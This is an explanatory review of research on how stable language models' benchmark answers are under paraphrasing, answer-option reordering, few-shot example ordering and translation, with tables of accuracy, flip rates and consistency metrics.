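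Some of this improvement reflects higher accuracy, so it helps to compare models of similar accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on TruthfulQA with a fragile share of 23%, while Qwen-3 14B with reasoning scored 76.1% with a fragile share of 15%. This suggests that reasoning makes answers more stable as well as more accurate. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the results cover 405 questions for GPT-4.1 and only 293 for Qwen-3 14B, and the missing questions may have been the difficult ones.

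The researchers conclude that reasoning improves consistency on average across the four benchmarks, but SimpleQA is an exception. Reasoning helps with arithmetic, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. On SimpleQA, it made the original result and the majority vote disagree more often for four of the six Qwen-3 sizes. The disagreement rate for the largest model rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, while its accuracy stayed around 4%.

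*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested *chain-of-thought prompting*, which asks a model to write out its steps. Each model generated five chains of reasoning per question, and a vote among them decided the answer. Among the models that could do this reliably, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, but consistency fell by about 7%. Many of the other models generated faulty steps. Qwen-3 has a built-in reasoning mode, which may account for the difference.

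### Asking the model to reword the question itself

If a model can answer some wordings of a question but not others, it might do better by rewording the question several ways before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tried this *self-paraphrasing* with seven models on part of SimpleQA, and the share of correct answers rose for six of them. They describe the method as a way to recover knowledge that the original wording did not bring out.

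The full results are less encouraging:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3 8B mainly became more willing to guess. Qwen-3 8B's share of correct answers rose by 1.3 points and its share of wrong answers by 28 points. GPT-4o became more cautious and was the only model whose share of correct answers fell. Only GPT-4.1 showed the intended effect, with a gain of 2.4 points. The experiment didn't measure whether the answers became more stable, which would require giving each model several wordings of the question to start from.

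### When the average does fall

Gains and losses from rewording don't fully cancel on multiple-choice tests either. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covers 34 models and nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini reworded each question five ways. The researchers then simulated 1,000 test runs, randomly choosing either the original or one of its rewordings for each question. On MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects, 28 models scored higher with the original wordings than in a typical simulated run, five scored about the same, and one scored lower.

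When questions were reworded, the models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of them on average, depending on the benchmark. The figure is probably higher for the better models. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores, close to guessing level, on every benchmark, as would happen if they always chose the same option number. If they did, their answers never changed, and the average for the other 28 would be about 18 to 36%.

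Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried a stronger kind of rewording on 100 MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each, then an indirect version that described the people or things in the question instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing. That is implausibly low for a strong reasoning model and suggests a fault in how the test collected its answers. Without DeepSeek-R1, the averages are 68.0%, 61.0% and 60.2%, so nearly all of the loss comes from the paraphrase, and the indirect description adds less than a percentage point.

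The averages also combine very different results. The best model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 83.3% to 69.8% on the paraphrases, while GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them easier for it to answer. With only 100 questions, chance could also explain part of its gain. Reddy and Karmakar attribute the general fall to models having seen MMLU questions during training. They didn't publish results for individual questions, so the number of correct answers each model lost, before counting any it gained, is unknown.

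### Do model rankings survive?

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and a drop in accuracy that affects every model equally doesn't affect that choice. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that rewording the questions changed the models' rankings little. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order.

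*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It found that the ranking of six models changed in 63% of cases after a single edit to the questions. But the edits included typos and stray quotation marks as well as rewordings, and the paper counted any change of order, even a swap between neighbours. For rewordings alone, in prompts without worked examples, the correlation between the old and new rankings averaged 0.84 to 0.89. Among six models, two or three swaps between neighbours are enough to produce a correlation in this range.

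The two findings are compatible. The 34 models in the first study had average scores from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap places. Rewording seldom moves a model far up or down a ranking, but it can easily reverse the order of two models a point or two apart. Buyers choosing between the top two models on a leaderboard are usually comparing scores that close.

### The newest models tested

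None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and there is no sound way to extend their figures to those models. Romanou and colleagues tested two leading models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with three styles of rewording:

| Model | Original | New vocabulary | New sentence structure | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 78.7% |
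| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 69.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, had almost the same accuracy in every style. Its answers may have been stable, or newly correct answers may have offset newly wrong ones. The researchers don't report all-correct accuracy or how many answers changed, so we can't tell which. GPT-5 lost about 5 points in each style. It also lost nearly 4 points when the only edit was to add spaces around punctuation, so some of the loss may not have come from the wording. The researchers ran each test once, with GPT-5's reasoning at its lowest setting.

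*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models and harder changes to the questions. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original logic questions correctly. But across the reformulations of each question, GPT-5.4 was consistent 86.6% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini only 60.3%. Turning on reasoning raised the smaller model's consistency to 85.4% but did not improve the larger model's overall.

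Changes in logical form caused most of the difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% when the rewording only put a statement into the passive voice, but 72.4% when it turned the statement into its contrapositive. The contrapositive of "If it is raining, the street is wet" is "If the street is not wet, it is not raining". The two are logically equivalent, but recognising that takes a step of reasoning that most rewordings of a factual question don't require.

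## How much depends on the order of answer options and worked examples?

Rewording a question may slightly change its meaning. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question mostly avoids this because the words stay the same, but it still changes many answers. In a May 2026 test of 18 models using six different orders, the three steadiest models changed their choices on about one question in ten, and the smallest model did so on almost four in five. The order of the worked examples in a prompt can also matter, though there is less recent evidence about it.

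### When the answer follows the letter

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The correct option was "flashlights and extra batteries", and one of the wrong ones was "hats and sunscreen". The model picked the flashlights wherever they appeared. The researchers then compressed the model by storing most of its parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16. The compressed model answered A in all four orders they show, so it chose the flashlights only when they were option A.

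*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. The first option is normally labelled A, so a preference for the letter A looks like a preference for the first position unless a test separates the two.

The compressed model still had some information about the right answer. Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities it gave each option over the four orders, and the flashlights came first with 0.38, while the runner-up had 0.24. Each option had been A once, so averaging cancelled out the preference for A. They used a fixed rule to find a question where this happens, so the example shows how the effect works but not how common it is.

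### Rotating the options or trying every order

Testers mostly use one of two protocols. *Rotation* moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats until every option has been in every position. Four options have four rotations: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. *Full permutation* uses every possible order. Four options have 24 orders, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million.

Testing only the four rotations takes less computation than testing all 24 orders, but it keeps most neighbouring options together. Option B comes straight after option A in every rotation except the one where A is last. To break up these pairs, Zheng and colleagues added the reversed order DCBA to the four rotations when they trained models to ignore option order. A model's choice can also stay the same across the four rotations but change in one of the other 20 orders, so the flip rate under rotation is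 a lower bound on the rate across all 24, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* points out.

The best-known scoring rule for rotations is CircularEval, from *MMBench* (2023), a test for models that read images as well as text. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers every rotation correctly. In the paper's example, a model counting the apples in a picture picks the right number in three of the four rotations and gets no credit. CircularEval is all-correct accuracy with the rotations as the perturbation set. It often takes fewer than four runs per question, because testers can stop at the first wrong answer.

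### What guessing would score

Here is how three ways of answering without any knowledge would score on four-option questions, each asked in all four rotations:

| Strategy | Mean accuracy | All-correct | Any-correct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the letter A | 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Guess afresh every time | 25% | 0.4% | 68% | 98% |
| Guess one option and stick to its text | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

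The correct option is A in one of the four rotations, so a model that always picks A gets every question right once and wrong three times. Its flip rate is 100% because A stands for a different option each time. The 0.4% for fresh guessing is the chance of guessing right in all four rotations, which is (1/4)⁴, or one item in 256.

Mean accuracy is the same for all three strategies. All-correct accuracy is close to zero for two of them, but it is 25% for a model that always picks the same answer text for an irrelevant reason, such as its length. Under a majority vote, always picking A produces a four-way tie on every question, so the score depends entirely on the rule for ties.

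OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, came close to these baselines. It scored 36.7% on *MMBench* with one order per question and 2.6% under CircularEval. We can't tell from these two scores whether it guessed afresh each time or kept choosing the same letter.

The chance of passing by guessing afresh on each ordering also falls quickly as the number of options rises. A guesser gets both orders of a two-option question right 25% of the time, but gets all seven rotations of a seven-option question right only once in 823,543 attempts. *MangaUB* (2024), a test about Japanese comics, has some questions with seven options. It adds a majority-vote score for questions with more than four options because CircularEval is so strict on them.

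### Why scores from different protocols can't be compared

On *MMBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 85.1% with one answer order per question and 74.3% under CircularEval. A smaller open model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, scored 75.8% and 67.2%. GPT-4V leads under both protocols, but a reader who took its CircularEval score from one paper and LLaVA's single-order score from another would rank LLaVA first.

Measured sensitivity to order also depends on how many orders are tested. Khan and colleagues used eight per question, four rotations of the list of options and four rotations of the reversed list. The uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B gave different answers to two orders about 42% of the time, but its answer changed at least once across the eight orders for 77% of questions. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 28% and 55%.

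Even mean accuracy can shift for reasons unrelated to the model. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared single-order scoring with two ways of scoring rotations of the answer options. Some models scored higher when each rotation counted as a separate question than they did with a single order. Questions with more options have more rotations, so they weighed more in the average, and some of them were easy. Model rankings were broadly the same under single-order and all-rotations scoring, which suggests that comparisons within one protocol are fairly safe.

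*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for LLaVA on 191 questions about images, with the answer options in every possible order. The options had no letters, and the model chose by scoring the text of each one. It got 50.3% of questions right in the original order, 46.6% on average across orders, and 28.3% in every order. It made the same choice in every order for 61.3% of questions, so it consistently chose a wrong answer for about a third of all questions.

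### Early measurements

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst option orders. They used the answer key to find these orders separately for each model and question, so each gap is in effect any-correct accuracy minus all-correct accuracy.

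On logic puzzles with three options, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 97.3% with the best order for each puzzle and 84.2% with the worst. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, 98.7% and 24.6%. Random guessing could produce a gap that wide without any position bias. A model that guessed afresh in each of the six possible orders would get 91% with the best orders and 0.1% with the worst.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested that a model changes its answer when it is uncertain between two or three leading options and their positions determine which one it picks. For example, both models were sensitive to option order on a question about what most shop goods are even when they are on sale, where the leading choices were "overpriced" and "expensive".

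Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, a different team from the one behind the 2026 training study, measured the bias more directly. They moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter:

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

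With every correct answer at A, LLaMA-30B would have overtaken GPT-3.5. In the original order it was 14 points behind.

The same researchers then tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. They calculated accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last, barely changed it (5.1). Removing the letters and asking for the option's text reduced it to 1.0. GPT-3.5's bias therefore seems to have come more from the letters than from the positions, but some other models were still biased towards certain positions without the letters. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and asking it to consider them fairly did not help.

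*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) tested ten open models on MMLU and on two versions with the answer options shuffled. Its score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one, and is averaged over the two shuffled versions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 51.7% to 38.0%.

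The paper's title is easy to misread because its score, like all-correct accuracy, can't rise above the original accuracy. The drops therefore count lost answers but not gained ones. Llama lost about 6% of its correct answers in an average shuffle, and Gemma lost more than a quarter. Gupta and colleagues also found that over 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling breaks that order, which might make some questions slightly harder.

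### Measurements on recent models

The May 2026 tests come from Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. They put each question to the models in six orders and counted a flip if the chosen option changed in any of them, whether or not it was correct. These are some of their results for option order:

| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% |
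| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% |
| Average of all 18 models | 36% |

Random variation causes some of these flips. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let users switch off random sampling in these reasoning models, and Google's models can vary slightly even with sampling off. To measure this effect, Paruchuri and colleagues gave two Gemini models each question six times with the options in the same order. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, they estimated that reordering accounted for about 51 to 75% of the flips. But six orders are a tiny fraction of those possible with ten options, so testing more orders would have found more flips.

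*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found even fewer changes. It shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test once and counted how often answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The leading models changed on 0.5 to 6.2% of questions and small models on 25 to 30%. The lower figures are not surprising, because one shuffle gives a model fewer chances to change its answer than six orders do, and this test ignored switches between wrong options. About as many answers became right as became wrong, and the paper concludes that the models had no systematic position bias.

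Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four cheaper models with rotations on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge:

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | Science accuracy | Science flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
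| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

All four models changed their answers less often on the easier science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU but changed its answers slightly more often. A few of these changes may be due to how the questions were written. In the MMLU sample, 78 questions had an option that referred to the others, such as "all of the above", which makes less sense at the top of a list.

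Asking the models to reason before answering had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU rose by 7.3 points and its flip rate fell by 7.2. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 6.5 points and became much more even across the four letters, with the standard deviation falling from 5.6 points to 0.8. But Llama still changed its answers almost as often, with a flip rate of 53.3%, down from 54.7%.

### Results from all 24 orders

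The March 2026 training study by Zheng and colleagues is one of the few to test every order. Before any training, two of its models had these results:

| Model and test | Mean accuracy | Majority vote | Share of orders with the most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 73.0% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU sample | 54.2% | 57.0% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 27.3% | 27.2% | 40.0% |
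| Qwen3-32B, school science | 94.5% | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU sample | 76.5% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 40.4% | 46.7% | 59.9% |

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama's most common choice covered 40% of the orders. That is only slightly above the roughly 35% expected from random guessing, where one option comes up more often than the others by chance. A majority vote raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on all three tests, by up to 6 points, but didn't help Llama on GPQA because Llama lacked the knowledge for voting to work. The study doesn't report how many multiple-choice questions the models got right in all 24 orders.

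It does report all-correct accuracy for tasks in which the model judges which of two texts is better. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot replies, Llama-3.1-8B was right 59.6% of the time on average, but right in both orders for only 22.2% of pairs. Random guessing would give 25%. Llama chose the same text in both orders for about a quarter of pairs, compared with half for random guessing, so it must have been choosing by position or label on many of the others. Qwen3-32B was right in both orders for 70.3% of pairs, and training on reordered texts raised Llama to a similar level.

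### How often answers change and where they land

Llama's result in Hanna and Feng's reasoning test shows that a model can change its answers often without favouring any letter overall. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* describes the relationship exactly. Suppose a tester rotates every question and works out what share of all answers falls on each letter. A common bias score is the standard deviation of those shares. A question with a stable answer contributes one answer to each letter, since its chosen option visits every position once. Only questions whose answers change can make the shares uneven, and so

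bias score = flip rate × skew,

where the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those changing questions alone. A model that flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets a score of 0.03. So does a model that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30. The second model has far more stable answers, but the bias score can't distinguish the two.

One way to reduce the bias is to divide out a model's general preference for each letter, but this mainly lowers the skew and leaves most of the fragile answers fragile. Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse stops about a third of the flipping questions from flipping, though some of those settle on a wrong answer.

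The paper also supports the 2023 idea that position matters when a model is unsure. It covers 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and measures the gap in probability between each model's two leading options. When a question whose answer changed with the option order was compared with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap about 85% of the time in a typical case. This also held among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the result isn't just another sign of low accuracy.

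*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the questions from a set of legal tests and made models choose from the options alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. In the May 2026 tests, where it could read the questions, the same model changed its choice on only 20% of them. A strong position bias can therefore have little effect on an ordinary score, because it mostly matters when the model has to guess.

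### The order of worked examples

*Few-shot prompting* means putting worked examples in a prompt, and *zero-shot prompting* means leaving them out. The examples can affect the answer without permanently changing the model. The model reads the examples and the question as one sequence and tends to continue the pattern, so an example near the end may influence the answer more than one near the beginning.

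*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced this process in small open models that read twelve examples. The parts that look up relevant examples gave more weight to later ones, with the last example getting about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, all else being equal. Other parts had the opposite effect, and changing the order did not change how strongly the models preferred the right answer on average, though individual answers could still have changed.

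The classic study of example order is *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Yao Lu and colleagues, 2022). According to a summary in *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some orders brought models close to the best results of the time, while others left them near guessing level. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and sorting news stories by topic.

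Li and colleagues found smaller effects when they tested 14 open models and GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. They chose ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten random orders and scored every prompt on 500 questions. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. GPT-5-nano was slightly more sensitive to the order (2.3) than to the choice of examples (2.0).

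A standard deviation of 2 points is large for a test of 500 questions. Even if every answer were a separate coin toss, it would be only 2.2 points. Some orders therefore probably help on many questions at once. The researchers' next experiment supports this. The order that did best on a separate set of practice questions did almost as well on the real test as the best order chosen with hindsight. But the best order for one mathematics test was no better than average on another.

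*OptiSeq* (2025) reports bigger differences. With three examples, accuracy varied across the six possible orders by about 12 points on a programming task and 17 on classification. These figures probably compare the best order with the worst, which gives a larger number than a standard deviation. Three examples also can't cover all four topics in one of its news tests, whereas Li and colleagues included two examples of every topic.

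Adding more worked examples doesn't always reduce the effect of their order. Earlier studies found that it did, but they looked at tasks that involved little reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared accuracy across five random orders and found that when the examples include written-out reasoning, order matters more as the number of examples grows.

The only evidence for stronger models is a side experiment by Paruchuri and colleagues on Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3. Reordering the worked examples changed at most 0.5% of answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems, but 32 to 54% of answers on 156 programming tasks. There are many correct ways to write a program, so some of those changes may be harmless. The team left the experiment out of its main comparison, partly because people increasingly use these models without worked examples.

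Few-shot tests are still used, but some recent work relies on them less. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues put five examples in every prompt, following the original design of MMLU. *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, from 2026, uses five-example prompts only to check its main results. The number of examples can also change the effect of option order. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B tended to avoid the letter C with no examples and to favour it with five.

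## Does a correct answer survive translation into another language?

Translation replaces every word of a question, so it tests a correct answer more severely than most rewordings. How many answers stay correct depends heavily on the subject. Recent models do almost as well on mathematics problems in other languages as in English. But on questions about facts found mainly in one language's sources, the leading models of early 2025 lost about a third of their correct answers in translation.

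*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports one of the best results. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 172 exam questions in Spanish and in English. The model got 171 right in each language, and its answer differed from the key on the same question both times, so all 171 correct answers survived translation. Several other models' answers also differed from the key on that question, which dates from 2011–2012, so the key may be wrong.

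### Equal scores can hide different answers

In the same test, GPT-6 Luna got 168 questions right in each language. One of its four misses in each language was the question with the doubtful key. All 168 correct answers survived translation if the other three misses were also the same questions in both languages, and 165 did if they were all different.

The range is much wider at lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in English and 70 in Spanish. It misses 30 in each language, so at most 60 questions have a miss in either, and at least 40 are right in both. At the other extreme, the same 70 are right in both. The gap in average accuracy is zero throughout, but the other measures change:

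| | Least overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 40 | 49 | 70 |
| Right in English only | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Right in Spanish only | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Wrong in both languages | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Agreement in correctness | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| Transfer from English | 57% | 70% | 100% |
| Overlap ratio | 40% | 54% | 100% |

The first row is all-correct accuracy with the two languages as the perturbation set. *Agreement in correctness* is the share of questions the model gets right in both languages or wrong in both. *Transfer* is the share of the questions it gets right in English that it also gets right in Spanish. The *overlap ratio* is the number of questions it gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one, which equals all-correct accuracy divided by any-correct accuracy.

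*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures transfer rather than agreement, because agreement also gives a model credit for failing in both languages. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, measures agreement by counting how often a model picks the same option across languages, right or wrong. On two hard tests, GPT-4o was more accurate than two of Google's Gemma models but less consistent.

The accuracy gap between two languages can understate how many correct answers fail to survive translation. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) reports a model's results on paired cybersecurity questions in English and Korean. Before extra training, the model got 15.1% of the questions right in both languages, 28.2% in English only and 13.0% in Korean only. Its accuracy was 43.3% in English and 28.1% in Korean, a gap of about 15 points. But of the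 questions it got right in English, it got 65% wrong in Korean. The questions it got right only in Korean partly offset this loss in the overall accuracy.

All-correct accuracy becomes stricter as a tester adds languages. If each of 11 translations independently kept 95% of a model's correct answers, only 57% would stay correct in all 11. In practice, different translations tend to cause errors on the same questions, so the decline should be slower. Even so, *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge in Asia, found that consistency fell sharply as answers had to agree across more languages.

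### Measuring consistency by ranking

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) is an early systematic study of this question. BLOOM-3b, an open model with 3 billion parameters, completed one factual sentence correctly in English, Spanish and Vietnamese but not in Hungarian or Greek. It completed another with the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese.

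To count both kinds of consistency, they proposed RankC, which compares how a model ranks a list of candidate answers in two languages. For a question with N candidates,

RankC = Σ wⱼ × P@j, with wⱼ proportional to e^(−j),

where the sum runs from j = 1 to N, and P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights add up to 1. With ten candidates, the top choice carries 63% of the weight, the top two 23% and the top three 9%. A model that swaps its first and second choices but keeps the rest in order scores 37%, even though its answer has changed.

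On about 6,800 questions in 17 languages, BLOOM-3b averaged 25% on RankC, which measures how similarly a model ranks candidate answers in two languages. Two random rankings of ten candidates would average about 16%, so the model was not far above chance. Making BLOOM five times larger raised the average by only about 2 points. Studies published in 2026 still use RankC, but the BLOOM models are far weaker than current ones.

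### Facts that appear in one language

Well-known facts are a poor test of transfer, because a model may have learned them separately in each language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, therefore looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as one about Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages.

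They report transfer and *overall success*, the share of cases where the model is right in both the source language and the target language:

| Model | Overall success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred answers much better between languages that share a script. Its score was highest from German to Indonesian (100%) and lowest from Portuguese to Japanese (23.5%), though there were only 16 German questions and 28 Portuguese ones.

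In most of these losses, the model probably understood the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3% when Goldman and colleagues added the relevant Wikipedia text in its original language. The model could usually connect a question in one language with a text in another, so its main difficulty was recalling the fact.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) found a similar loss. Native speakers wrote questions of local interest in 31 languages, and translators put the non-English ones into English. The best models had an overlap ratio of 46%. For a model equally accurate in both languages, that would mean about 63% of its correct answers survived translation, which is close to the ECLeKTic results.

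### Separating translation from chance

Transfer can fall below 100% even if translation has no effect. Model B, the hypothetical model that gets every item right 80% of the time, would score 80% on transfer between any two languages in which it did equally well.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, correct for this by asking each question ten times in each language. They plot each question's success rate in the target language against its success rate in the source language and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the *Hardness Adjusted Transfer* (HAT) score. If the score is 0.8, a question that the model gets right 50% of the time in the source language is expected to be answered correctly 40% of the time in the target language.

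The correction changes some conclusions. On ECLeKTic, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had a transfer score of 61%, compared with 53.5% for the 20B version. Both had a HAT score of about 0.82, so the larger model's advantage came from knowing the source facts more reliably. On a version of MMLU-Pro in 29 languages, the gap between English and the other languages was 6.4 points for Gemma-3 27B and 2.7 points for the 1B version. The 1B model's gap was smaller because it had fewer correct answers to lose, and its HAT score was worse (0.58 against 0.77).

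Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models and found clear progress over time on two of their three tests. The median HAT score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on grade-school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on the MMLU-Pro version. They consider both tests nearly solved, though they acknowledge that newer models may have seen the questions in training. The third test, ECLeKTic, showed no such trend. Its scores were much higher when languages shared a script (0.79) than when they didn't (0.62). Sharing a script made almost no difference on the other two tests, which depend less on recalling names and facts.

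In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) considered two ways an answer might fail to transfer between languages. The model might favour a different answer in the second language, or it might favour the same answer but vary more between attempts. Combining many attempts would make the two languages disagree more in the first case and agree more in the second.

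They collected ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining the answers reduced the differences between languages. On ECLeKTic, the combined answers were indistinguishable between languages for about 90% of questions, and transfer rose by up to 12 points. This suggests that many answers lost in translation are fragile rather than missing. It doesn't mean that variation caused 90% of the losses, because the 90% includes questions the models had no trouble translating.

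One example shows that deterministic decoding can make a model consistently wrong. The organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. With random sampling on, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dates averaging 1991.7, with a spread of about 8 years. With sampling off, which makes decoding deterministic, it gave 1986 every time.

### Is the translated question still the same question?

Faulty translations can lower a model's accuracy through no fault of the model. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but the German version gave the discount on every additional glass. Another problem asked how many girls were not in the girl scouts, and the German version left out "not".

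The grading program also misread French number formats, such as "2.000" for two thousand. GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Fixing how the program read answers added 10 points to the French score, and correcting errors in the questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

This correction may somewhat overstate the models' performance. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty questions among those that most strong models got wrong, then checked that models could solve the new versions. This process removes bad translations, but it might also have made some questions easier.

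A few bad translations can cause most of the failures that appear when a strong model is tested in another language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents on translated tasks and estimated that translation defects affected at most 6.4% of the dataset. But among tasks that an agent reliably completed in English and never completed in translation, defects explained 59% of the failures. A strong model fails few correctly translated questions, so faulty translations cause a large share of its failures. Rewording questions within one language can create the same problem.

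Machine translation doesn't always lower scores. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that two models did at least as well on machine-translated questions as on human-translated ones in 43 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev, by contrast, found that machine translation cut average scores by 2 to 34%, depending on the model. They used Google Translate on questions full of local names, which may be harder to translate than the school exam questions in *mmPISA-bench*.

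Grading can also create a false language effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English replies on *MultiLoKo* were in a form that the automatic grader couldn't parse, so the model scored 24 points higher in the local languages than in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore left it out of their comparison.

### When the correct answer depends on the country

A translation can be accurate and still change the correct answer. A question in Portuguese about the speed limit could refer to Portugal or Brazil. If a model gives a different limit when asked in German, it may have assumed that the user is in Germany. The two questions then have different correct answers, so they are not variants of one item, and the difference doesn't show that the original answer was fragile.

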